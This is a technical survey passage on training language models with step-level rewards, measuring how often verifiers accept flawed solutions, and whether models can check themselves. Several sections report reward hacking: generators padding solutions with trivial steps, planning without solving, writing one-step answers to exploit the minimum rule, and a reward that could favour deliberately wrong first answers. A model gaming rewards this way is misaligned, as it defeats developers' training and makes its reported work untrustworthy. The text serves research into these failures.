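In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning made majority voting more accurate but did not increase the share of problems that the model solved at least once in several attempts. The training apparently made correct answers more frequent on problems the model could already solve sometimes, rather than enabling it to solve new ones.

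### Why adding up step scores can reward padding

In the correct solution above, the PRM gave steps 1 and 4 the same score, but step 1 gets four times as much credit only because more steps follow it. A generator can therefore gain credit by adding easy steps that the PRM is sure to score highly. The next table compares ways of combining raw scores when a correct step scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1.

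| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 correct steps | 3.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The same work split into 12 correct steps | 10.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 3 correct steps and 1 wrong step | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 11 correct steps and 1 wrong step | 10.0 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

When step scores are summed, a padded solution with a mistake scores far higher than a short, flawless one. Subtracting the group's mean, as GRPO does, doesn't remove the incentive to pad, because any step with an above-average score still adds credit. Averaging the step scores is safer, but padding still reduces the effect of the mistake.

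*ScalePRM* (2025) reports this problem with a reward that gave 60% of the weight to the verifier's overall verdict and 40% to the average correctness of the steps. Generators learned to split simple operations into many small steps, which steadily raised the training reward, but the resulting models did worse than those trained with any other formula in the comparison. Models trained with the best formula averaged 44.0% accuracy on three mathematics tests, compared with 41.1% for models trained only on the verifier's overall verdict. Step scores can therefore add useful information, but a bad formula can make the model worse than leaving them out.

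*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) bases the credit on the lowest score instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. Suppose a PRM that can give negative scores rates four steps 0.9, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.6. Summing the scores from each step onwards gives credits of 1.6, 0.7, −0.1 and 0.6, so the wrong step is hardly penalised. The minimum rule gives −0.7, −0.7, −0.7 and 0. In practice, the method uses a smooth version of this rule that gives low scores more weight.

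In one of the team's training examples, the response began with three planning steps, which the PRM scored highly, followed by six solution steps, some of which it scored negatively. Summation gave the planning steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave most of the solution steps negative credit. The minimum rule gave all nine steps negative credit. A generator trained with summation learned to plan without ever solving the problem.

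Training collapsed almost immediately with summed scores. Generators trained with the minimum rule did about as well as those trained on answer checks, in 30% as many training steps. Adding a small proportion of answer checks (10%) to the PRM's scores produced the best model, which averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

The minimum rule can be exploited too. A solution written as a single step has only one chance to get a low score, and some generators learned to write one step or none. Cheng and colleagues changed how they calculated the baseline to discourage single-step solutions. The answer checker also wrongly accepted some long, repetitive responses, which could make training collapse within five updates.

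### Why DeepSeek-R1 did not use step rewards

DeepSeek had used PRMs in 2024 but listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on its reasoning model. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, gives the reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes additional work. The developers also abandoned a tree search because they could not train a good enough model to guide it.

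DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first version of R1, with GRPO and fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. They found that a learned reward model might be exploited in large-scale reinforcement learning.

Steps are hardest to define outside mathematics, because reasoning there does not divide neatly into lines. Even people find steps hard to judge, and Shao, Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the human labels in PRM800K are wrong. They improved their results by updating the reward model on the generator's newer solutions, but this adds another stage of training. PRIME's continual updates reduce this extra training work.

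Later evidence suggests that "inevitably" is too strong. Cheng and colleagues prevented one kind of exploitation by changing how they combined the scores, although their best model still needed some answer checks. Two methods from 2026 don't use a learned verifier's step scores as rewards.

### Checking intermediate claims with a program

In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the generator to state its reasoning as claims that a program can check. They call this verifiable process supervision and test it mainly on chess.

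The researchers first fine-tuned models on 10,000 chess positions with analyses in a fixed format. Each analysis covers three possible moves and ends by naming the best one. For each move, it gives what the move captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. The fixed format lets a program find every claim and check it against the rules of chess or the output of Stockfish, a strong chess program. The researchers had to design the intermediate decisions themselves, whereas existing guidelines supplied them in the medical reviews described earlier.

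During GRPO, the total reward is

*R* = *R*_format + *R*_accuracy + λ Σ *w*ₖ *r*ₖ, summed over the kinds of claim *k*,

where *r*ₖ is the score for one kind of claim, from 0 to 1, *w*ₖ is its weight, and λ sets how much the claims count overall. The weights add up to 1 and shift during training towards the claims that the model gets wrong most often. If μₖ is the recent average score for claim *k*, its weight is proportional to exp((1 − μₖ)/*T*), where *T* controls how sharply the weights differ. With two kinds of claim that average 0.98 and 0.38, and with *T* = 0.5, the weights would be 23% and 77%. A minimum weight prevents the training from neglecting the easier claims.

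| Model and training | Best move found | Error in claimed chance of winning | Chosen move matches the model's own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, format only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for the move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reward for the move and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, format only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for the move | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
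| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reward for the move and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Rewarding only the move more than doubled accuracy but made the written analysis much worse. In nearly 70% of positions, the Llama model chose a move that its own analysis did not rate highest. Rewarding the claims as well corrected this and barely changed accuracy. A small Qwen model showed the same pattern on GSM8K, where adding rewards for intermediate arithmetic raised the share of correct calculations from 65.8% to 90.5% but left final-answer accuracy at about 76%.

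These improvements are partly expected, because the tests measure the same qualities that the reward covers. Kim and colleagues also had three language models rate the chess analyses from 1 to 5. At nearly equal accuracy, the Qwen model trained with claim rewards averaged 3.42, compared with 2.58 for one trained only on moves. However, the model trained only on moves had not learned the fixed format, which alone may have made the other model's analyses clearer.

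As with any reward for written steps, the results don't show that the models used their analyses to choose their moves. The chess experiment also relied partly on a learned reward, since the reward for the move came from a neural network that predicts the chance of winning.

### Using criticism as a prompt instead of a reward

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, keep a learned verifier but show its comments to the generator instead of converting them into rewards. Training alternates between three kinds of update in the ratio 9:3:1:

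1. The generator solves problems and earns reward for right answers.
2. The verifier comments on each step of a solution and then judges the final answer. It earns reward if this last judgment is correct.
3. The generator retries some failed problems with the verifier's comments in its prompt. Again, only right answers earn reward.

Suppose the generator writes 72 − 40 = 36 in step 3 and gives the answer 9, and the verifier flags that step as wrong. The generator then makes new attempts from steps 1, 2 and 3. The prompt for attempts from step 3 includes the verifier's criticism of the subtraction, while the other attempts continue from the correct steps before their starting point. Starting earlier helps if the verifier flagged the wrong step, or if an earlier step was correct but unhelpful.

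This design limits the damage from a false comment. If every attempt based on the comment fails, all the rewards in the group are equal, so every credit is zero and the generator learns nothing from them. But the paper's claim that this guarantees harmless improvement is too strong. The generator may reach the right answer through bad reasoning after a false comment, and an answer check would still reward that reasoning.

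The team compared STRIDE with GRPO trained only on answer rewards and with TANGO, an earlier method that also trains a verifier alongside the generator but turns the verifier's verdicts into step rewards. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and four covering logic, code, common sense and tables.

| Training | Qwen 7B, mathematics | Qwen 7B, other | Llama 8B, mathematics | Llama 8B, other |
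|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.8 | 52.8 | 27.5 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, answers only | 37.0 | 57.6 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| TANGO | 46.1 | 61.1 | 33.5 | 52.3 |
| STRIDE | 51.1 | 64.9 | 36.0 | 54.2 |

Every generator trained for 200 steps, but TANGO and STRIDE used additional computation to train their verifiers. The Qwen results for GRPO and TANGO come from TANGO's own paper.

A further experiment on 500 MATH problems shows how much each part of the method contributes. GRPO alone scored 74.6%. Restarting failed solutions from several points without any comments raised this to 79.1%, and adding the comments raised it to 84.6%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from the extra attempts. When Zhang, Ma and colleagues also added numerical step rewards, accuracy fell to 82.6%.

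The comments mattered most for problems on which all of the generator's ordinary attempts had failed. Such problems provide no training signal for GRPO, because every solution gets the same reward. With comments and several starting points, the generator solved 6.8% of them. This is a small share, but it gives training some correct solutions to reinforce.

### When step rewards beat answer rewards

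Step rewards have helped most clearly when training on answers stalled. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes training agents to analyse data over a series of actions. With outcome rewards alone, the agent's outputs became less varied and its reward stopped rising after 200 training steps. The reward kept rising when step rewards were added. The resulting model scored 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two tests of data analysis, and beat the outcome-trained model on both. Unlike the outcome-trained model, it also became more likely to solve a task at least once in three attempts.

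TANGO's advantage over answer rewards depended heavily on the model. In mathematics, it was 9.1 points for Qwen but only 1.2 for Llama, which gained nothing on the other subjects.

In other experiments, step rewards did not lead to more correct answers. In DeepMind's 2022 experiment on school mathematics, PRM and ORM rewards resulted in almost identical final-answer errors. Verifiable process supervision improved the written reasoning but not the accuracy. With the minimum rule, PRM rewards reached about the same accuracy as answer checks in fewer training steps. Adding step rewards to STRIDE made it worse.

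The successful methods mostly keep the answer check and add step rewards to it. TANGO, for example, reduces the weight of its step rewards as training continues. *VeriGate* focuses on adding step feedback without losing the reliability of the answer check. The answer check is a sensible starting point for a developer with a good answer key, and step rewards are worth trying if training stalls or if the written reasoning itself matters.

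## How often do verifiers miss errors, and what does that cost?

A verifier can accept a flawed solution or reject a correct one, and its overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. If 90% of solutions have no errors, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time but catches no errors. Tests of error-finding therefore measure separately how well a verifier catches errors and how well it recognizes correct solutions.

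### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the source of many scores in earlier sections, does this for mathematics. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve Qwen and Llama models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Three experts with doctoral-level training looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more experts and kept the solution only if three gave the same answer. The team discarded about 30% of solutions this way, so the test leaves out many cases that people found hard to judge.

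Let *E* be the share of flawed solutions in which a verifier names the first wrong step, and *C* the share of flawless solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*EC* / (*E* + *C*).

A verifier that accepts everything has *C* = 100% and *E* = 0, so it scores 0, although the ordinary average would be 50%. The original results were:

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
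|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| *Math-Shepherd* PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |

The first three are general models that wrote out an analysis, and the others are PRMs that only output scores. PRMs then improved quickly, and in 2025 Qwen's 72-billion-weight PRM reached 78.3. Pandit and colleagues call this the state of the art, although o1-mini had scored higher. *GPRM* (2026) still lists o1-mini's 87.9 as a reference score for new verifiers.

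Verifiers' remaining weakness is mostly in finding errors. On Omni-MATH, o1-mini accepted 91.7% of the error-free solutions but identified the erroneous step in only 74.8% of the flawed ones. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports the same imbalance for a language model used as a judge. The paper's process reward model beat that judge by 8 points on GSM8K and 14 on OlympiadBench.

These figures don't measure how many flawed solutions a verifier would accept. A verifier that places the error in step 6 when it is in step 4 gets no credit, but it still rejects the solution.

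### Judging every step

*PRMBench* tests verifiers on each step of a solution and sorts the errors by type. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite flawless solutions from PRM800K to include particular faults, such as a false statement, a contradiction or a missing condition. The test has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels. The average solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. Volunteers checked a tenth of the examples and judged more than 92% of the alterations correct, so a few per cent of the labels may be unreliable.

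The main metric, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for identifying wrong steps and one for correct steps. People scored 83.8 and random guessing 50. The best models were o1-mini and an experimental Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, both at 68.8, though o1-mini judged only 394 of the examples. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 68.2.

The separate accuracies show how lenient some of these verifiers are:

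| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B (PRM) | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B (PRM) | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 reasoning model | 89.0% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |

Gemini had one of the two highest overall scores and still missed half of the wrong steps.

Planted errors may differ from the errors that generators make on their own. PRMBench's original solutions also come from PRM800K, which many PRMs have trained on, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves those PRMs out of its PRMBench comparison. PRMBench scores had almost no correlation with success at best-of-8 (−0.05), as expected from the flaw in best-of-N tests described earlier.

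### Harder and open-ended problems

Weak generators and problems with short answers make ProcessBench easier for verifiers, and *Hard2Verify* removes both advantages. Its 200 solutions come from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and 78.5% of them answer open-ended questions, mostly proofs. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading the solutions' 1,860 steps and marked 42% wrong.

At finding the first error, Qwen's large PRM scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, down from 58.0. GPT-5 did best with 69.7, followed by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B with 60.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 52.5. The weak verifiers failed because they accepted nearly everything. Llama's summary scores for judging every step imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught about 10% of the wrong ones.

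Letting a verifier reason for longer helped. The step-level score of gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote among up to 16 quick reviews by the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly improved on a single quick review. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking each step takes careful thought, which several rushed judgements don't provide.

Newer models have not closed the gap: GPT-5.5 accepted over a quarter of the invalid proofs in the university-level test described earlier.

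### Subject, length and style

Verifiers lose accuracy on material that differs from their training data, but some lose far more than others. Between GSM8K and the harder Omni-MATH, Skywork-PRM-7B dropped 50 points and o1-mini only 11. Solutions to harder problems also more often reach the right answer despite a wrong step. In ProcessBench, 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH. A verifier that mainly judges whether the answer looks right therefore does much worse on the harder problems.

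A verifier that is useful in one subject can be harmful in another, as in the search experiment where a mathematics verifier lowered accuracy on school science. *LSR-Ben* (2026) tests error-finding in nine areas of logic and science. For PRMs, it uses labelled examples from each area to set that area's cutoff between "correct" and "incorrect". Developers without such examples can't adjust the cutoff this way, so they will probably get somewhat worse results than the benchmark suggests.

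Longer solutions give a verifier more chances to make a mistake, and the position of an error can also affect whether the verifier catches it. In PRMBench, ReasonEval-7B and the *Math-Shepherd* PRM caught late errors more often than early ones, while the commercial models' performance varied little with position.

Process reward models (PRMs) mostly overlook padding, probably because a redundant step can still be correct. On solutions with redundant steps, they averaged 50.5, about the same as guessing. Qwen's large PRM scored 50.4 on these solutions but 73.7 on false statements. This weakness helps explain why generators can earn reward by padding.

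Confident wording did not obviously make errors harder for the process reward models (PRMs) to detect. They averaged 64.2 on errors stated with great confidence and 61.5 on ordinary false statements. However, the confident errors first appeared at step 11 on average and the others at step 8, which may have made the confident ones easier for some PRMs to detect. A fair test would compare errors that differ only in tone.

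The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. When Pandit and colleagues asked models to judge every step instead of only finding the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The layout of a solution may have a similar effect, but ProcessBench can't measure it because Zheng, Zhang and colleagues had a model divide every solution into steps of similar size.

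### What false acceptances cost

Suppose that a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. How far one can trust an accepted solution depends on how often the generator succeeds. Out of 1,000 solutions, the verifier would accept:

| Generator's success rate | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
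| 50% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The verifier is equally good in all three rows. On hard problems, the few correct solutions that it accepts disappear among the many wrong ones. In general, if the generator succeeds with probability *p* and the verifier accepts a share τ of correct solutions and a share *f* of wrong ones, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

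precision = τ*p* / [τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

When only 1% of the generator's solutions are correct, accepting every correct solution would raise the verifier's precision only from 8.3% to 9.2%. Cutting the false acceptance rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise it to 48%. A good score on a test with similar numbers of flawed and flawless solutions is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust the same verifier on problems the generator almost never solves.

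### Why more attempts don't make an accepted answer more reliable

An obvious response is to keep sampling until the verifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for how often this works. On each attempt, the verifier accepts a correct solution with probability *a* = τ*p*, and accepts some solution, right or wrong, with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the attempts are independent, the chance of ending up with a correct solution within *N* attempts is

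*S* = (*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*].

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first factor is the precision from the previous formula, and *N* doesn't appear in it. Rejected attempts leave no trace, so an acceptance on the fiftieth attempt is exactly as reliable as one on the first. With the verifier above:

| Attempts allowed | 20% generator: right / wrong / no answer | 1% generator: right / wrong / no answer |
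|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% / 8% / 74% | 1% / 10% / 89% |
| 10 | 66% / 29% / 5% | 6% / 62% / 32% |
| 50 | 69% / 31% / 0% | 8% / 91% / 0% |

For the weaker generator, going from one attempt to fifty mostly replaces missing answers with wrong ones.

When problems vary in difficulty, later acceptances are less reliable. Suppose that the generator succeeds 20% of the time on half of the problems and 1% of the time on the others. An acceptance on the first attempt is then correct 51% of the time, but one on the tenth attempt only 27%, because the verifier has already accepted an answer to most of the easier problems.

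Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often a verifier accepts incorrect programs. They used the unit tests of HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, as the verifier, and a much larger collection of tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the larger collection more often. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

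The researchers then gave a correct program 1 point, subtracted a fixed number of points for a wrong one, and gave 0 for no program. Even when computation was treated as free, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and for some weak models it was zero. By the calculation above, accepted answers at 69% precision raise the score on average as long as the penalty for a wrong one is below 2.25 points, but at 8% precision the penalty must be below 0.1 points.

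A stronger generator helps even though its mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that verifiers accepted a larger share of wrong programs from more capable generators, and *Hard2Verify* shows a similar pattern for proofs. But stronger generators also make fewer mistakes. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions. If a generator is right 20% of the time and the verifier accepts 10% of its wrong solutions, 31% of accepted solutions are wrong. If a stronger generator is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 20% of its wrong solutions, only 5% of accepted solutions are wrong.

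As *N* grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of correct solutions among those the verifier scores highest. That share may be higher or lower than the verifier's ordinary precision. If it is low, accuracy can fall as *N* grows, as it did for the first GSM8K verifier.

Checking the same solution again can raise precision, unlike generating a new solution. If two checks made independent mistakes, requiring both to accept would let through 81% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones. For the generator that is right 1% of the time, precision would rise from 8% to 45%. Real checks are less independent, since a third of the wrong answers in one of Iyengar's tests got past at least six of eight model judges.

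### Two kinds of mistake in theory

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies what it takes to learn a verifier that rarely accepts errors. The paper calls accepting an incorrect step a soundness mistake and rejecting a correct step a completeness mistake. The generator can usually try again after a completeness mistake, but after a soundness mistake it builds the rest of the solution on the error.

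In this setup, the verifier sees one solution after another, predicts where the first error is, and then learns the true location from an expert. Suppose the correct way to judge steps is one of 1,024 candidate rules. The verifier can make whichever prediction is most common among the rules that have agreed with the expert so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the verifier makes at most 10 mistakes in total.

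A verifier that must never accept an error has to be far more cautious. It can accept a step only if all the remaining rules accept it, and a false rejection may eliminate just one rule. In the worst case, it makes 1,023 mistakes, all of them false rejections. Allowing even a few soundness mistakes makes a great difference:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Upper limit on all mistakes, 1,024 rules |
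|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 44 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 9 or more | 10 |

These limits are calculated from a general bound in the paper and hold for any set of 1,024 rules. Balcan and colleagues also define the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension, which gives the exact limit for a particular set. They prove that some learner never makes more mistakes than this limit, and that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer with the same allowance.

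They then use the verifier to improve a weak generator. If the generator writes a correct next step half of the time, it completes a ten-step solution correctly only 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). With a perfect verifier and up to 11 tries at each step, it would succeed more than 99% of the time. But if the verifier accepts 90% of correct steps and 10% of wrong ones, each accepted step is correct with probability 0.9. False acceptances accumulate over the ten steps, so only about 35% of finished solutions are correct (0.9¹⁰), which is still far better than the generator alone.

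The main theorem therefore makes the limit on wrong solutions depend only on soundness. If the verifier can make at most *M*ₛ soundness and *M*꜀ completeness mistakes while it learns, and ε is the total error that the developer will tolerate, then with high probability the trained system gives a wrong solution to at most a share

εₛ = ε*M*ₛ / (*M*ₛ + *M*꜀)

of new problems. With limits of 1 and 99 and a total allowance of 10%, that is 0.1%. The corresponding share for completeness, 9.9%, adds only to the problems on which the system says "I don't know". This doesn't contradict the limit on resampling. The low error comes from training the verifier until it rarely accepts a wrong step at any point in the process, retries included.

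However, a false rejection can also lead to a missed error. Balcan and colleagues construct a generator that starts proposing a new kind of wrong step after the verifier rejects a correct one. If the verifier was trained only on examples of perfect checking, its training won't have included that kind of step, and it may accept it. Their training method avoids this by letting the verifier make its own mistakes during training and having an expert label what follows.

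The guarantees rest on several strong assumptions:

- One of the candidate rules agrees with the expert on every step.
- The expert is available throughout training, or each training problem comes with a complete list of its correct solutions.
- On most problems, the generator has at least some minimum chance of writing a correct next step whenever its work so far is correct.
- New problems come from the same distribution as the training problems.

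The third assumption rules out dead ends. In the Countdown example, 6 × 75 = 450 was correct arithmetic but didn't lead to the target, so the expert would have to count it as wrong. The first assumption is probably the hardest to satisfy. Even with reference solutions, ProcessBench's experts could not agree on the first error in many solutions, so there may not be a single expert verdict for a rule to match. The paper derives its limits on mistakes for simple, precisely defined sets of rules, and a neural verifier has no such guarantee.

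## Can a model check itself, or does it need a second model?

The easiest way to verify a model's answer is to ask the same model to look at it again. Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again with the review in its prompt. It did up to two rounds of review, and nobody told it whether its first answer was right. One of the tests was CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

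| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2, 70 billion weights | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

The small drops mean little, since GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test and a two-point drop is four questions. But no model improved, and some got much worse. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look relevant, asking for a review pushed the model towards a different option. Llama-2 lost less accuracy on GSM8K after one review when the request was worded in two other ways, but neither wording improved its results.

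### Why earlier results looked better

Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same kind of review, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model could never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key this way, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 84.3% on GSM8K and 89.7% on CommonSenseQA.

Guessing would have done nearly as well on the second test. Each question has five options, so someone who knows that an answer is wrong can pick another at random, and then a third if that one is wrong too. This would correct half of the errors and raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%.

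Other gains came from unequal comparisons. In one method, three copies of a model criticise each other's answers over two rounds, which takes nine responses. This method scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%. Self-Refine reported a rise from 44.0% to 67.0% on a writing task, but the method's feedback prompt explained the task better than its first prompt did. With a fuller first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and reviewing its answers lowered the score to 75.1%.

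### Training a model to correct itself

None of these models had been trained for this kind of review. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model for it in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on examples of corrected solutions, which helped little. The model learned to fix the mistakes in its training examples but not the ones it made after fine-tuning, and it often repeated its first answer with few or no changes. Ordinary reinforcement learning also led the model to keep its first answer, because a model gets full reward if it answers correctly at once and then changes nothing.

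Their method, SCoRe, therefore has two stages:

1. The model earns reward only for its second answer, and a penalty keeps its first answers close to those it gave before training. It can then raise its reward only by improving the second answer.
2. Both answers earn reward, and the second also earns a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which reimplements SCoRe, sets α to 10. Two right answers then get a total reward of 2, correcting a wrong answer gets 11, and changing a right answer to a wrong one gets −9. A model could therefore get more reward by deliberately answering wrong first and then correcting itself, but this apparently did not happen in the original experiment, where first answers became more accurate.

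| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | First answer | Second answer | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuned on pairs of wrong and right solutions | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The paper's abstract reports that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6%. Before training, the model's second attempt scored 11.2 points lower than its first, and after training it scored 4.4 points higher. Of that 15.6-point change, 14.4 points came from turning fewer right answers into wrong ones, so the model had mostly learned when to leave its work alone. On the HumanEval programming tasks, however, training Gemini 1.0 Pro in the same way raised the share of fixed programs from 7.9% to 15.2%, and the second attempt scored 12.2 points higher than the first.

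Self-correction also made better use of computation. With 32 solutions per problem, a plain majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while splitting the 32 between first attempts and corrections raised it by 10.5. The contribution of each stage is less certain. Leaving out the first stage or the bonus cut the gain on MATH roughly in half, but on a test of 500 problems that is a difference of about ten problems. SCoRe also needs an answer key during training, and Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of correction.

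SCoRe trains solving and correcting together. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained solving and judging separately to see how each affects the other. They rewarded one copy of a small Qwen model for right answers and another only for correctly judging its own solutions, in batches that were half right and half wrong. In the table, solving is the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and judging is the accuracy of verdicts on another model's solutions.

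| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training a model to judge improved its solving about as much as training it to solve did. After training to judge, the largest model also needed only about a quarter as many tokens per problem. Training to solve did not reliably improve judging in the two smaller models, so Chen and colleagues call the relationship asymmetric. But in the largest model it improved judging almost as much as training to judge did, so the asymmetry may not hold for bigger models.

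The solver was also fairly easy to match. On MATH problems, majority voting with the smallest model scored 52.2% before any training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. Alternating between the two kinds of training beat training only to solve by 0.9 to 2.5 points at every model size.

### What a second model adds

A separate checker can differ from the generator in its context, its training and what it was rewarded for. It can be given the solution without the conversation that produced it. If it was trained differently, it may make different mistakes. Rewarding a generator for its answers doesn't particularly encourage it to report its own faults. DeepSeekMath-V2's developers, for example, found that their proof generator overrated its own proofs.

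| Checker | Fresh context | Different training | Reward for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator, in the same conversation | No | No | No |
| A second copy, in a new conversation | Yes | No | No |
| A copy with further training as a verifier | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Another developer's model | Yes | Yes, though the data may overlap | Only if it trained as a verifier |

A second copy of the same model provides only a fresh context, but that helps. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) presented models with the same error either in their own output or in somebody else's text. Many models corrected it only in somebody else's text. The blind-spot rate, roughly the share of errors that a model can correct elsewhere but leaves in its own text, was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*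 (2026), the rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not start checking without a cue, so a prompt may provide some of the benefit of a second copy.

Having a model check its answer in a new conversation does not correct mistakes that come from its weights. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six open models answer questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six in a new conversation, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of a judge accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. At these ratios, a judge that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept about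 70% to 90% of its own.

Hiding the proposed answer and having the model solve the problem again did not help much either, because the model repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. Asking a narrower question worked better. For example, if two candidate answers place an abnormality on different sides of the body, a fresh copy of the model that has not been shown either answer can be asked which side the abnormality is on. This kind of check caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. Medical images are an especially hard case, and false acceptances were 22 to 34 points less common on general image questions.

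In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared checkers on nine text tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. They measured how much more accurate the accepted solutions were than the generator's solutions overall. This gain was smallest when models checked themselves, larger with checkers from the same family, and largest with checkers from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions resembled their own.

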